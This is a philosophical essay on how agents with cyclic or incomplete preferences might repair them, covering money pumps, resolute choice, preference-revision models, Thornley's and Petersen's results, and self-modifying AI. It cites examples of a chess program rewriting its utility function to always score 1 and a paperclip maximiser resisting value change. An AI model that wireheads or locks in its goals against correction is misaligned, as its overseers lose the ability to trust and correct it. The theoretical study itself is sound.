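To reach this result, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz assume only that the agent stays rational, and trusts itself to stay rational, in situations it can reach without a mistake. Suppose that refusing the first offer were rational. The agent would then reach the second offer still trusting itself to be rational. If refusing that offer were also rational, the agent would expect to take C at the third. But it prefers B to C, so it should take B at the second. An agent that refuses the first offer would therefore end up with B. Since it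 prefers A− to B, refusing the first offer is a mistake, which contradicts the supposition. Remembering its past choices would not help the agent, because it pays at the first offer, before it has made any.

If each preference in the cycle survives a difference of one cent, however much the agent is already paying, a longer series of offers can get it to pay $1,000,000.02 to keep A. The first offer is the most expensive, and each later one is a cent cheaper, so the trader needs just over 100 million possible offers. The agent receives only the first offer, but it has to believe that the trader would make the others. Gustafsson holds that whether an agent is rational cannot depend on the luck of whom it meets, so the need for such a trader hardly affects the verdict on rationality. It matters a good deal for predicting what the agent will do, because the agent may never meet one.

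Foresight can also hurt an agent when nobody is trying to exploit it. In Rabinowicz's *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (2001), the agent reasons its way to a self-defeating choice, again without assuming that it would trust itself after a mistake. As Gustafsson and Rabinowicz explain in a footnote, the agent can stop immediately and have A, or pass up A, then B, then C, and have A with a bonus. It foresees that it would stop at B if it went on, and it prefers A to B, so it stops immediately and misses the bonus. Events could easily present an agent with choices in this order, though the agent would only miss a benefit and nobody would take anything from it.

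Similar arguments can be made against other kinds of incoherence. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, consider people who prefer betting on an urn with exactly half red balls to betting on an urn with an unknown share, whichever colour they are betting on. They show that such a person's preference between certain bets will reverse whatever the person learns, and they use this reversal to build a money pump that also avoids the strong form of backward induction.

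### Resolute choice

A resolute agent would escape the Upfront Money Pump. Resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended in 1990, means considering every available outcome, adopting a plan that leads to an acceptable one, and following it even when the agent's current preferences favour abandoning it. The agent resolves to keep A and refuses all three offers, including C, which it prefers to A.

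Rabinowicz points out that being resolute requires an acceptable outcome to aim for. A cycle is benign if at least one option is worth choosing when all of them are available, and vicious if none is. A resolute agent with a vicious cycle therefore has no acceptable plan to stick to. The persistent trader can exploit an agent with either kind of cycle, because the agent only faces two options at a time.

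Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how resolute choice might work and rejects them all. On one account, the agent follows its plan against its own preference at the moment of choice. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because the agent's preferences already reflect everything it cares about, and the original reason for the plan no longer applies. On another, the agent makes itself unable to accept the offer of C. But the original problem did not include that option, and the agent could be pumped again in a version of the problem where the option was expensive.

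An agent might instead want to be steadfast, or to avoid being money-pumped. Gustafsson answers that any such wish is one of the agent's ordinary preferences, and that it would be strange to want either thing for its own sake. By the time the agent is offered C, the chance to lose money has passed, and it has no more reason to honour the plan than a sunk cost. A milder policy is to follow a plan only until the agent prefers to leave it. This doesn't help an agent with cyclic preferences, because it does prefer to leave, but it matters for agents with preferential gaps.

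The remaining account, which bears most directly on repair, is that the agent revises its preferences when it adopts the plan, so that it prefers A to C by the time the offer comes. This blocks the money pump, but Gustafsson remarks that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". An agent that has to drop its cyclic preferences to avoid the pump has repaired them, even if only for as long as the plan lasts.

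Gustafsson's case against acting contrary to one's preferences is less secure. In *Choosing Well* (2023), the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou argues that cyclic preferences can be rational, and that an agent who has them should sometimes choose against them. Anyone with cyclic preferences who chooses from A, B and C all at once must take one option even though they prefer another. Thoma, discussing the book, sees no greater problem with doing this over a series of choices if it is acceptable in a single choice. Under the uncovered-choice rule, applied to the whole series, the agent should refuse A−. Gustafsson would reply that by the last offer only A and C are left, and the agent prefers C. They disagree about whether rationality applies to series of choices or only to each choice separately, and neither side has an argument that would persuade someone who holds the other view.

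Rabinowicz takes a position in between. He thinks resoluteness is a useful ability that people have to different degrees, but that rationality does not require it. Suppose a wife prefers B to A and A to C, and her husband prefers C to B. They own everything jointly and trade separately. A trader can swap A for B with her, B for C with him, and C for A with her, charging for each swap. The couple loses money, although neither spouse has cyclic preferences and both act sensibly. Rabinowicz thinks a person at different times can be like the couple, poorly coordinated without being irrational at any one moment.

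For self-repair, an agent's ability to be resolute may matter more than whether resoluteness is rational. People's resolve often fails, but if a system could adopt a rule against paying for what it already holds as easily as it could edit its preferences, the threat of loss would give it no reason to edit them instead.

A 2001 proof by the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden supports the same conclusion. They formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and added a requirement of maximal opportunism, meant to stop an agent from avoiding pumps by turning down good trades. They proved that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency conditions. They had to add two further conditions to maximal opportunism to derive choices that fit a consistent ranking. Their result is compatible with the Upfront Money Pump, which assumes fixed cyclic preferences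 and decision-tree separability, because it shows only that avoiding pumps does not by itself guarantee coherence.

### Judging a repair without a utility function

An agent that can rewrite itself has to judge each possible rewrite by some standard. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied the choice of standard in a model where every action also sets the agent's next policy or utility function. Their best-behaved agent maximises

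E[ Σ γ^(k−t) · u_t(h_k) ], summed over all steps k from the present step t onwards,

where h_k is the history up to step k, γ is a discount factor below 1, and u_t is the utility function the agent has now. The expectation takes into account that a modified agent will act differently. Everitt and colleagues call this agent realistic, and prove that if it starts with an optimal policy, it will only ever make modifications that are harmless by its original utility function.

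The result fails if either feature is missing. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then. For example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. It makes the change and then receives maximum utility forever, whether or not it wins at chess. An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function but doesn't foresee that a modification will change what it does later. It is therefore indifferent to whether it modifies itself, and may damage itself by accident.

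An agent with cyclic preferences cannot be realistic in this sense, because it has no u_t to put in the formula. If it judges repairs by its present preferences, one pair at a time, it runs into the cycle over repairs. If it judges each repair by the preferences it would have afterwards, all three reversals look perfect, since each gives the agent its new favourite. Becoming indifferent between everything would be a much worse repair, but it also looks perfect by this standard. The agent would then satisfy all four axioms, and nobody could make it lose anything it cared about, so coherence alone does not prevent the chess program's mistake.

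The agent's present preferences do, however, give it a reason to reject total indifference as a repair. It prefers A to A−, and an agent indifferent to everything would trade A for A− whenever asked. A test of this kind, which rejects any repair likely to lead to covered outcomes, would rule out some disasters but would not determine which of the three reversals to make. Nobody has proved a safety theorem for it.

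Even an agent with a utility function may not get the full protection of the 2016 result. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, considered agents that fall slightly short of perfect rationality. If an agent's choices can be worse than optimal by up to ε, then after t steps of possible self-modification it may be losing as much as

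min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1−γ) ),

where the second term is the most it could ever obtain. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss grows about tenfold every 22 steps and reaches the maximum of 10 at step 67. Discounting is responsible: seen from the first step, a loss of 10 at step 67 counts for only about 0.01, which is within the agent's margin of error. Agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs, utilities or discount rates do not get worse over time. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would decline this way. But a system that set out to repair its preferences would be making choices about its own future with some margin of error, and that is the kind of error that can compound.

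### A fault without a trader

Many defenders of money-pump arguments would say that traders are beside the point. The philosopher David Lewis, writing about the betting schemes known as Dutch books, noted that there are few crooked bookmakers and that one can refuse to deal with them. In his view, such a scheme reveals that a person has two contradictory opinions about the value of one transaction, which is irrational whether or not it is risky. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) discusses a version of the money pump that Gustafsson built on the same idea. This version has no trader. The agent makes a single choice from A, B and C and, as Davidson and colleagues had pointed out, will prefer another option whichever one it picks.

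Levy objects that an agent's preferences between pairs of options need not settle what it wants from a larger set. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering and staying home to Rome, but prefers mountaineering to staying home, because staying home when he could be climbing would be cowardly. Given all three options, Maurice can happily go to Rome. Gustafsson would remove the cycle by treating staying home as a coward and staying home without cowardice as different outcomes. Levy accepts that such redescription has to stop somewhere, or no preferences would count as cyclic. But he argues that even an agent with a real cycle may see the options differently when all three are present, and be content with one.

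Rabinowicz raises a different doubt by arguing that someone can face a sure loss without any fault in their thinking. Suppose a person believes there is a 1 in 5 chance that they will be brainwashed into giving a hypothesis a probability of 1/2 when the evidence warrants 3/4. A bookmaker sells them a bet for 1 that pays 5 if the brainwashing happens, and another for 15 that pays 20 if the hypothesis is true. If there is no brainwashing, the bookmaker refunds the second bet. If there is, the bookmaker buys it back for 10. Every price is fair by the person's beliefs at the time. Without brainwashing, they lose 1 on the first bet. With it, they gain 4 on the first bet and lose 5 on the second, so they lose 1 either way, even though their distrust of their future self is reasonable.

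Rabinowicz concedes that the analogy can be challenged, because an agent with cyclic preferences doesn't expect anyone to tamper with its mind. But the analogy does establish that the grounds for an attitude count as well as its consequences, and cyclic preferences can have respectable grounds. In an example Rabinowicz takes from George Schumm, someone who can't distinguish very similar shades compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. Box 1 has a nicer red than box 2, box 2 a nicer blue than box 3, and box 3 a nicer green than box 1. In every other comparison, the shades look the same. The person therefore prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1, since the preferred box in each pair is better in one respect and no worse in any other respect the person can see.

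This is awkward for the charge of contradiction, because the principle that produces the cycle is very close to the one that rules out being pumped. Under both, an option is preferable if it is better in some respect and worse in none. If shades that merely look the same count as equal, every box is worse than some other box, so the principle rules them all out. To rule out only the pumped outcome, it must apply only to pairs that are identical apart from one difference, such as A and A−.

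Contradictory beliefs are a fault because they can't all be true. Preferences can be at fault in the same way only if there is something they can get wrong, and Thoma argues that there is. People deciding between jobs begin with attitudes to pay, status and so on, and only near the end form a preference between the jobs, which may misrepresent those attitudes. This also gives Grace an answer. The academic's approval of each trade was a fallible summary of such attitudes, while the missing $60 is a loss of something the academic cares about directly.

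The academic's own preferences may contain such an error. Preferring A to B means a full professorship is worth over $500 more than an associate one. Preferring B to C means an associate professorship is worth over $500 more than an assistant one. Preferring C to A means the two steps together are worth less than $1,000. If the values of the two steps can be added together, at least one of these judgements is wrong, and the academic has a reason to find out which, even if the dean never calls. Perhaps $500 seemed too small to matter when it came up on its own. In that case the academic should reverse both preferences for rank and put C first, and the cycle over repairs no longer prevents the change. The owner of the ornaments has no mistake of this kind to look for. They have a good reason not to pay for a box they already own, but it is much harder to say what reason they have to change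 their preferences.

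## Theory: one inconsistency, several repairs

The owner of the three boxes of ornaments has no mistake to correct, but might still want to remove the cycle. Reversing any one of the three preferences would remove it, and wanting to be coherent gives the owner no reason to choose one reversal over another.

Dropping a preference has the same effect here as reversing it. If the owner drops the preference for box 3 over box 1 and keeps the other two, transitivity still puts box 1 above box 3. *Parameterizing edge modification problems above lower bounds* (2015) explains that this holds for larger sets too. When an agent has ranked every pair, deleting the fewest preferences needed to remove all cycles amounts to reversing them.

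An agent with ten such cycles, on ten unrelated subjects, can repair them with one reversal each in 3^10 = 59,049 ways. If two copies of the agent pick a repair at random for every cycle, the chance that they end up with the same preferences is 1 in 59,049. For any given cycle, they will pick different repairs two times in three, and will then disagree on two of its three pairs. On average, they will disagree on about 13 of the 30 pairs.

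### Four options

When cycles overlap, the choice of which preference to blame can move an option from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Consider an agent with these six preferences:

A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A, B ≻ D, D ≻ A, C ≻ D.

The agent's preferences contain a cycle among A, B and C and another among A, B and D. Both cycles include the preference for A over B. If the agent reverses that preference, both cycles disappear and the ranking is B, C, D, A.

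Suppose instead that the agent notices the cycle among A, B and C first, and blames the preference for C over A. After reversing it, the agent still has the cycle among A, B and D, and has created a new one, because it now prefers A to C, C to D and D to A. Reversing the preference for D over A is the only single change that removes both cycles. The agent makes that change and ends up with the ranking A, B, C, D.

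So A comes last or first depending on which preference the agent decides is mistaken. The second route takes two reversals where one would have been enough, but the agent may never notice, since its second reversal was the smallest repair available at that point. If it later checks its work by undoing just one of the two reversals, a cycle comes back whichever one it undoes, so both look necessary.

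### Rules for choosing what to give up

An agent could look at all its preferences together and change as few as possible. Slater (1961) applied this idea to people's pairwise comparisons of objects, looking for the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers. In the four-option case, that ranking is B, C, D, A. But rankings can tie, as Slater illustrates with a cycle of three objects. For the agent with ten separate cycles, all 59,049 repairs tie.

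Computer scientists call this task the minimum feedback arc set problem. Alon, in *Ranking tournaments*, and Charbit, Thomassé and Yeo (2007), in *The Minimum Feedback Arc Set Problem is NP-hard for Tournaments*, independently proved that it is NP-hard even when the agent has compared every pair, which is strong evidence that no method can solve all large cases quickly. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026) proves that a smallest set of reversals always breaks every three-option cycle and contains no unnecessary reversals. But a larger set can also have both properties, as the two reversals that put A first do, even though one reversal would be enough.

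An agent with limited computing power can still find a ranking that needs close to the fewest reversals. *How to rank with few errors* (Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy, 2006) gives a method that comes within any chosen percentage of the minimum, and for a given percentage its running time grows only polynomially with the number of options. However, two rankings can need a similar number of reversals and still put the options in very different orders.

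Counting reversals also gives strong and weak preferences equal weight. The agent could instead minimise the total strength of the preferences it reverses, and Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy's method also covers this version. Suppose C over A and D over A in the four-option case each have a strength of 2, and the other four preferences each have a strength of 5. Reversing the two weak preferences gives a total of 4, which is less than the 5 for reversing A over B, so A comes first. If the two weak preferences each had a strength of 3, their total would be 6, so the agent would reverse A over B instead and A would come last.

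The agent therefore needs a good measure of strength, such as the most it would pay for each swap. People's prices can depend on an arbitrary number they have just seen. There is also a problem that better measurement cannot solve. If strengths were differences on a single utility scale, they would cancel out around the cycle:

[u(A) − u(B)] + [u(B) − u(C)] + [u(C) − u(A)] = 0.

In a cycle of strict preferences all three strengths are positive, so they cannot add up to zero. The measure of strength is incoherent for the same reason as the preferences, and the agent has to decide how to correct it.

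Suppose the agent would pay $300 to get A instead of B, $20 to get B instead of C, and $10 to get C instead of A. Reversing the weakest preference gives the ranking A, B, C. But the agent might think that all three prices were equally likely to be wrong, and spread the error evenly. The prices add up to $330, so it would subtract $110 from each. A would then be worth $100 more than C, and C $90 more than B, so the ranking would be A, C, B. Both methods are reasonable, but they rank B and C differently.

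Formal models of preference revision, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and others adapted from the theory of belief change, usually start from a new preference that the agent has to accept. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone ranks three brands of mustard in the order A, B, C, then gets tired of A and comes to prefer C to A. The new preference does not determine where B goes, since C, A, B and C, B, A both fit it. One remedy is to specify which brand moves. The ranking becomes C, A, B if only C moves, and B, C, A if only A moves.

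Giving up as few preferences as possible does not always single out one repair either. *Efficient minimal preference change*, by Alechina, Liu and Logan, describes Alice, who ranks apples first, then pears, oranges and bananas. She learns that bananas are much healthier than apples and now prefers them to apples. Besides her old preference for apples over bananas, she has to give up at least two others. If she stops preferring pears and oranges to bananas, bananas move to the top. If she stops preferring apples to pears and oranges, apples move to the bottom and pears come first. The paper's fast algorithm for such cases always makes the first change. Bananas therefore come first because of a programming convention, and nothing in Alice's preferences supports that choice over the other.

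Some agents have preferences about their preferences. A smoker may wish not to want cigarettes, and the academic with the three contracts may wish to care less about rank, which would be a reason to put contract C first. Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, build a model on this idea, which they credit to the economist Amartya Sen. Their agent ranks 1 above 2 and 2 above 3, and then has to accept that 3 is better than 1. It cannot keep both of its original comparisons, so it keeps the one it ranks higher in a separate ranking of comparisons. If the two tie, it gives up both, which leaves option 2 unranked against the others. Haret and Wallner require only that the agent make such choices consistently, and leave open which comparison it should value more.

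An agent with this second ranking can use it to choose a repair, but the ranking may also be inconsistent. For example, the agent might care more about keeping its preference for A over B than its preference for B over C, more about B over C than C over A, and more about C over A than A over B. It would then need to repair its preferences about preferences first, and could face the same problem in doing so. An agent that cares only about which item it gets is already in a similar position, because its preferences over repairs form a cycle.

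### The order in which an agent reflects

An agent that never compares whole rankings may go through its preferences one at a time. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2004) studies agents that consider claims in sequence and let earlier verdicts bind later ones. Such an agent rejects a new claim that conflicts with what it has already accepted, even if the claim would have seemed plausible on its own.

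List (2002), a working paper, describes someone inclined to accept both sides of an argument about compulsory national service. On one side, young people should be free to plan their own lives after school, and if so, national service is unjustified. On the other, national service reduces youth crime, and if so, it is justified. From these inclinations, the person can reason validly to either conclusion, depending on which side they consider first. If they start with freedom, they reject national service and later have to deny that reducing crime would justify it. If they start with crime, they accept national service and end up denying that young people should be free to plan their own lives.

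List proves that two orders of reflection can lead an agent to opposite verdicts on a claim if and only if its initial views are inconsistent with respect to that claim. Whoever sets the order in which an inconsistent agent reflects can therefore influence its conclusions without telling it anything false.

The four-option agent can apply the same rule if it treats each preference as a claim and insists on transitivity throughout. It could consider its six preferences in 720 orders, which lead to five different rankings.

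| Final ranking | Preferences overruled | Orders that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, D, A | A over B | 348 |
| A, B, C, D | C over A, D over A | 116 |
| C, D, A, B | B over C, B over D | 116 |
| C, A, B, D | B over C, D over A | 96 |
| D, A, B, C | C over A, B over D, C over D | 44 |

If the agent considers the orders equally likely, it has a 48% chance of finding the ranking with the fewest reversals. The result would still depend on order if the agent gave priority to the newest claim. In a three-option cycle, it would then keep the last preference it considered, whereas under List's rule it drops that preference.

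*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) describes a program for language models that also favours earlier commitments. Models answered sets of related questions about shared facts. When a model's answers contradicted each other, the program first looked for a repair that retracted as few earlier answers as possible, and only then considered whether the newest answer had to change. The share of question sets with consistent answers rose from 56% to 94%. The shared facts determine which answers are right, so Salla and colleagues could check that accuracy had not suffered, but no such check was possible for the ornament owner's repair.

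### Why the accident can last

*Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) explains why an agent might not correct an unlucky repair, even as it becomes wiser. A self-modifying AI system has such a degree of freedom when it could have any of several properties and would want to keep whichever one it had. Yudkowsky's main example is the choice of utility function. Gandhi, who does not want to kill people, would refuse a pill that made him want to, because he foresees that he would then kill people. A system that wants only paperclips would likewise refuse to stop wanting them.

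Yudkowsky argues that a self-improving system would probably correct a poor understanding of general relativity, because it gets in the way of almost any goal. Wanting paperclips is different, because better physics would not reveal it to be a mistake. He argues that the same is true of some decision theories and of prior probabilities, the beliefs a system has before it sees any evidence.

The final rankings of the four-option agent are stable in this way. With the ranking A, B, C, D, it would refuse to switch to B, C, D, A, because it would then choose B when it could have A, and it would refuse the opposite switch if it had started with B, C, D, A. The safety result of Everitt and colleagues does not cover the choice of repair. It applies once the agent has a utility function, and it implies that the agent will then keep whichever one it chose.

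People may find it harder to settle into a preference they gave themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, in which a car salesman makes himself like useless accessories so that he can sell them better. After losing his job, he has the chance to get a car with all of them, but he remembers why he came to like them and doesn't act on the preference. Millgram concludes that the preference was never genuine. An agent that remembered picking its repair at random might also disregard the resulting preference. But it would still need some attitude that counted against preferences with such an origin, and the repair might not leave it with one.

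The possibility of several lasting repairs is consistent with the prediction that reflective agents become coherent, since every ranking in the table is coherent, but it makes their values harder to predict. An observer who knew all six of the agent's preferences, and knew that it would repair them, could not tell which of the four options it would choose without also knowing how it finds and resolves conflicts. Grace similarly doubts that there is a single right way for an agent to correct its incoherent preferences.

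An agent that foresees all this has a reason to delay. Suppose the academic thinks that one of the three possible reversals would correct a mistake, has no idea which, and would lose $500 by making a wrong one. Picking one at random has an expected cost of two thirds of $500, or about $333. Waiting costs the academic only 6 cents a year in expected losses to the dean, so the academic could take a whole career to decide. The busy trader loses $60,000 a year, or about $164 a day, so it should wait only if it expects to find the answer within about two days.

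Trying out a repair is risky because the agent may judge the trial by its new preferences. An agent that adopted the ranking A, B, C for a month would use that ranking to decide whether to end the trial. To avoid this, it would have to base the decision on something else, such as a record of its old preferences or another person's judgement. In a comment on Yudkowsky's article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that such features will not correct themselves, but suggests building systems that defer to what humans would endorse on reflection. Such a system could treat its current settings as temporary. Its final values would then depend on whether human reflection settles on one answer, which observation and simulations can partly test.

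### Weights, reasons and small changes

An agent can also postpone the choice by keeping several candidate rankings and giving each a weight. Suppose it keeps three rankings: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. In each, the first option gets 2 points, the second 1 and the third 0. With equal weights, every option averages 1 point, so the agent is indifferent. Its preferences are coherent, and it would still refuse to pay for a series of swaps that starts and ends with A, because having A and less money is worse on every ranking. If it later finds a reason to favour A, B, C, it can raise that ranking's weight to a half and lower the others to a quarter each. A then averages 1.25 points, B 1 and C 0.75.

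The agent has to average the scores, because a majority vote across the rankings would bring back the original cycle, as it did for the board of directors. Averaging requires a common scale. If the agent doubled the points in the ranking B, C, A, to 4, 2 and 0, B would average 1.5 and overtake A. Both scales describe the same ranking equally well, so the ranking does not determine which to use. Keeping weights lets the agent go on learning, but its choices still depend on where the weights and scales came from.

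Agents that made different repairs might come to agree if some reasons for preferring one thing to another did not depend on their current preferences. Followers of David Hume deny that reason can criticise a basic preference unless it conflicts with others. They do allow criticism of preferences that rest on false beliefs, such as preferring a toothpaste because of a mistake about what prevents tooth decay. Other philosophers think that some or all preferences are a kind of belief, which could be wrong even when consistent. If so, two agents might find the same errors and come to agree, but each would also have to care about finding them. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser, for example, could learn every fact about what is valuable and still make paperclips.

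Grace suggests that the choice of repair may not matter much, because a reformed agent will probably stay close to its original preferences. The four-option case partly supports this. Every final ranking keeps at least half of the original preferences, the most common one keeps five of the six, and none introduces a desire for something new. An agent with thousands of other preferences could leave nearly all of them alone. But Grace's guess is about how much an agent changes overall, and a small change can still affect an important choice. If offered all four options, the agent would choose B after 348 of the 720 possible orders of reflection, C after 212, A after 116 and D after 44.

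## Theory: incomplete preferences without exploitation

The second premise of the argument for self-repair is that incoherence exposes an agent to loss. Cyclic preferences clearly can do this, but a preferential gap is only a missing preference, and someone who cannot rank a career in law against one in music does not seem to lose anything as a result. If gaps are harmless, a reflective agent that examines them has nothing to repair.

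### Two swaps and a pay cut

Suppose this person has an offer of a law job, A. Call the music job B, and let A− be the same law job with $100 less pay. The person prefers A to A−, but has a preferential gap between B and either version of the law job. They know they will be offered up to two swaps.

The person can first swap A for B, and then swap B for A−. Their preferences allow both swaps, because they do not prefer A to B or B to A−. After both swaps, they have the job they started with, but with $100 less pay.

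The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this scheme in 1997. Gustafsson calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump. A souring is a version of an option that is worse in one respect and otherwise the same. The pump is non-forcing, because the person could refuse either swap without going against any preference. In a harsher variant, the trader lets the person choose A or B, then offers a slightly worse version of the one they turned down. The person now risks a loss whichever they choose first, but can still refuse the second offer.

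### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

Gustafsson builds a forcing pump by first arguing that the person should never have given up A. The argument has four steps.

1. Making both swaps is irrational, since the person knowingly ends up with A− when they could have kept A.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it is irrational, provided the agent's beliefs and preferences are in order. Nobody chooses a whole sequence at once, so a prohibition that applied at no particular moment could not guide anyone.
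3. The swap of B for A− is not irrational. By then A is gone, and the person has no preference between the jobs that are left. This step relies on decision-tree separability.
4. The swap of A for B must therefore be the irrational one. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent will in fact do later, so this swap is irrational even if the person would have stopped at B.

Under the resulting principle of precaution, an agent does not give up X for a later choice between Y and a soured X unless it prefers Y to the soured X. An agent that follows this principle escapes the Single-Souring Money Pump but remains vulnerable to another scheme. In that scheme, the agent holds A and knows that it will get up to four offers, which stop once it accepts one. B− is a slightly worse version of the music job. The table starts from the last offer.

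| Offer | If it accepts | If it refuses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth: swap A for B− | B− | A | Either |
| Third: swap A for B | B | A or B− | Accepts, since refusing could lead to B− and to nothing it prefers to B |
| Second: pay $200 to keep A | A with $200 less | B, from the third offer | Either |
| First: pay $100 to keep A | A− | B, or A with $200 less | Accepts, since refusing could cost it $200 and lead to nothing it prefers to A− |

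The agent pays $100 for a job it could have kept by refusing four times. Gustafsson concludes that its gaps are irrational, because rational preferences would never force an agent into such a loss.

The argument needs some further assumptions. If the gap remains after a small pay cut in the law career, it must also remain after some small worsening of the music career. The agent must also keep trusting itself to be rational in situations it can reach without a mistake, as in the Upfront Money Pump. Francis and Gustafsson concede in a footnote to *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) that pumps against gaps need more assumptions than the best pumps against cycles.

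The argument relies mostly on the agent paying as a precaution against its own later choices. An agent that considered each offer in isolation would refuse to pay for a job it already held. So would an agent that looked ahead and was sure it would break every tie in favour of the job it started with. Gustafsson replies that the four steps don't depend on any assumption about what the agent expects itself to do. The argument would be blocked if the agent's policy for breaking ties made it irrational to take A− later, but that would require denying decision-tree separability.

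### Thornley's rule

Thornley rejects the claim that any agent which cannot be represented as maximising expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy in some situation. None of the theorems usually cited for this claim states or implies it. These include the von Neumann-Morgenstern and complete class theorems. Leonard Savage's theorem and the Bolker-Jeffrey theorem are also cited, but neither mentions dominated strategies. Cox's theorem and the Dutch book arguments concern degrees of belief and do not constrain preferences. That leaves money-pump arguments, which are not theorems because they depend on assumptions about choice that may be false.

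Thornley denies the assumption of decision-tree separability. An agent with gaps in its preferences could follow the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The person who swaps A for B has turned down A, so the rule forbids them from then swapping B for A−, which is worse than A. They have no preference between B and A−, so keeping B doesn't go against anything they want.

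Thornley proves that, in general, the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent knows what offers are coming, can predict its own later choices, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent can take A or go on to a choice between X and Y. It will go on only if at least one of them is no worse than A. Now suppose the agent prefers X to Y, but the rule makes it take Y because X is worse than A. By transitivity, Y is also worse than A, so the agent would never have gone on. The same reasoning extends to longer series of choices.

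The rule also changes the calculation in the four-offer scheme. At the fourth offer the agent would already have turned down B, so it could not take B− and would keep A. At the second offer it would have turned down A−, so it could not pay $200. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to A or B. Neither is worse than A−, and A is better, so Gustafsson's precaution now favours refusing. At the first offer the agent has turned nothing down, so the rule alone does not forbid the payment, and the agent also has to look ahead to avoid it.

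An agent with cyclic preferences could use the rule too, but only by overriding one of its preferences. In the Upfront Money Pump, an agent that reached the last offer would have already turned down B, so the rule would stop it from taking C, which is worse than B. It would have to keep A, although it prefers C to A. Agents with gaps can follow the rule without overriding any preference, because their preferences don't settle the relevant choice.

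The AI researcher John Wentworth had suggested a simpler policy of trading only for something strictly better. It avoids the Single-Souring Money Pump but can miss a sure gain. If the person can swap A for B and then B for the law job with $100 more pay, Wentworth's policy leaves them with A, because B isn't strictly better than A and they never make the first swap.

Gustafsson defends separability, the principle that an agent's choices should not depend on options it has already passed up, as a claim about rationality. To support a prediction about AI systems, separability has to describe how advanced agents actually behave. Thornley sees no reason to expect this behavior from an agent that could avoid losses by remembering the options it passed up. The agent would avoid those losses even if considering past options were a philosophical mistake.

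### Objections to the rule

Many replies to Thornley's post dispute its title, arguing that the cited results are theorems and do bear on coherence. One commenter compared the title to saying there are no impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions sometimes fail. Thornley answered that people may use the term "coherence theorem" as they like, but that no theorem supports the step from avoiding dominated strategies to maximising expected utility. Others objected that nobody serious thinks every advanced system will be perfectly coherent, since the situations that expose an incoherence may never arise. Thornley regards that as a separate point, because an agent that follows the rule is safe even if those situations do arise.

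A more substantial objection is that decision theory concerns only what an agent does. An agent that remembers what it has turned down, and chooses accordingly, may behave just like one with complete preferences, and then how it stores its preferences hardly matters. Thornley replies, much as Grace answered Shah, that anyone who predicts that an agent will stop paying to go in circles must first say what its preferences are about. Once they have, Thornley adds, they can observe preferential gaps from outside. This answers the general objection but not a narrower worry, which Thornley accepted as a good one, that each choice an agent makes under the rule restricts its later choices until its behaviour shows few gaps.

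Another commenter pointed out that memory takes resources and that the world contains predators, whose attacks an agent cannot simply refuse. An agent with transitive preferences needs less memory than it might seem, because it can forget any rejected option that is worse than another rejected option. Predators are a problem for every agent, and completing one's preferences does not protect against them.

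Critics also asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. One participant suggested a system that leaves some options unranked because ranking everything would take too many resources, one that copies human values along with their gaps, and one that does nothing when a situation is unlike those it was trained on. Filling the gaps in the first system's preferences would waste resources.

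### Petersen's theorems

Thornley's proof covers trades with known outcomes and assumes transitivity. Sami Petersen relaxes both conditions in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing money pump works on it, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences permit but don't require doing so. An agent that is both is invulnerable.

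Petersen assumes strong acyclicity, also called Suzumura consistency, instead of transitivity. It requires that no chain of "at least as good as" leads back to its starting point if any link is a strict preference. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C, violates transitivity but satisfies strong acyclicity. The coffee drinker who cannot taste a single lump of sugar violates even this weaker condition, because two indifferences and a strict preference lead back to the same cup. Strong acyclicity holds exactly when some complete and transitive ranking would preserve all the agent's existing preferences and indifferences.

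The agent also needs a way of choosing when it cannot rank everything. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) proposes a rule called Strong Maximality. The agent discards every option that is worse than another, and then discards anything it considers exactly as good as a discarded option. Suppose it prefers A to B, is indifferent between B and C, and cannot rank A against C. It discards B and then C, which leaves A.

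Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality applies this to plans and adds a condition about the past. Among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent picks one that no other such plan strictly beat at an earlier point. This condition only narrows the choice among acceptable plans, so the agent never has to choose against a preference. How well the rule protects the agent from exploitation depends on how the agent looks ahead.

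| Type of agent | How it chooses | Known outcomes | Uncertain outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Treats each choice as if it were the only one | Unexploitable, using Strong Maximality alone | No theorem |
| Naive | Picks the best plan now and reconsiders at each step | Invulnerable | Invulnerable if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it |
| Sophisticated | Predicts its later choices and works backwards | Invulnerable | Invulnerable without that restriction |
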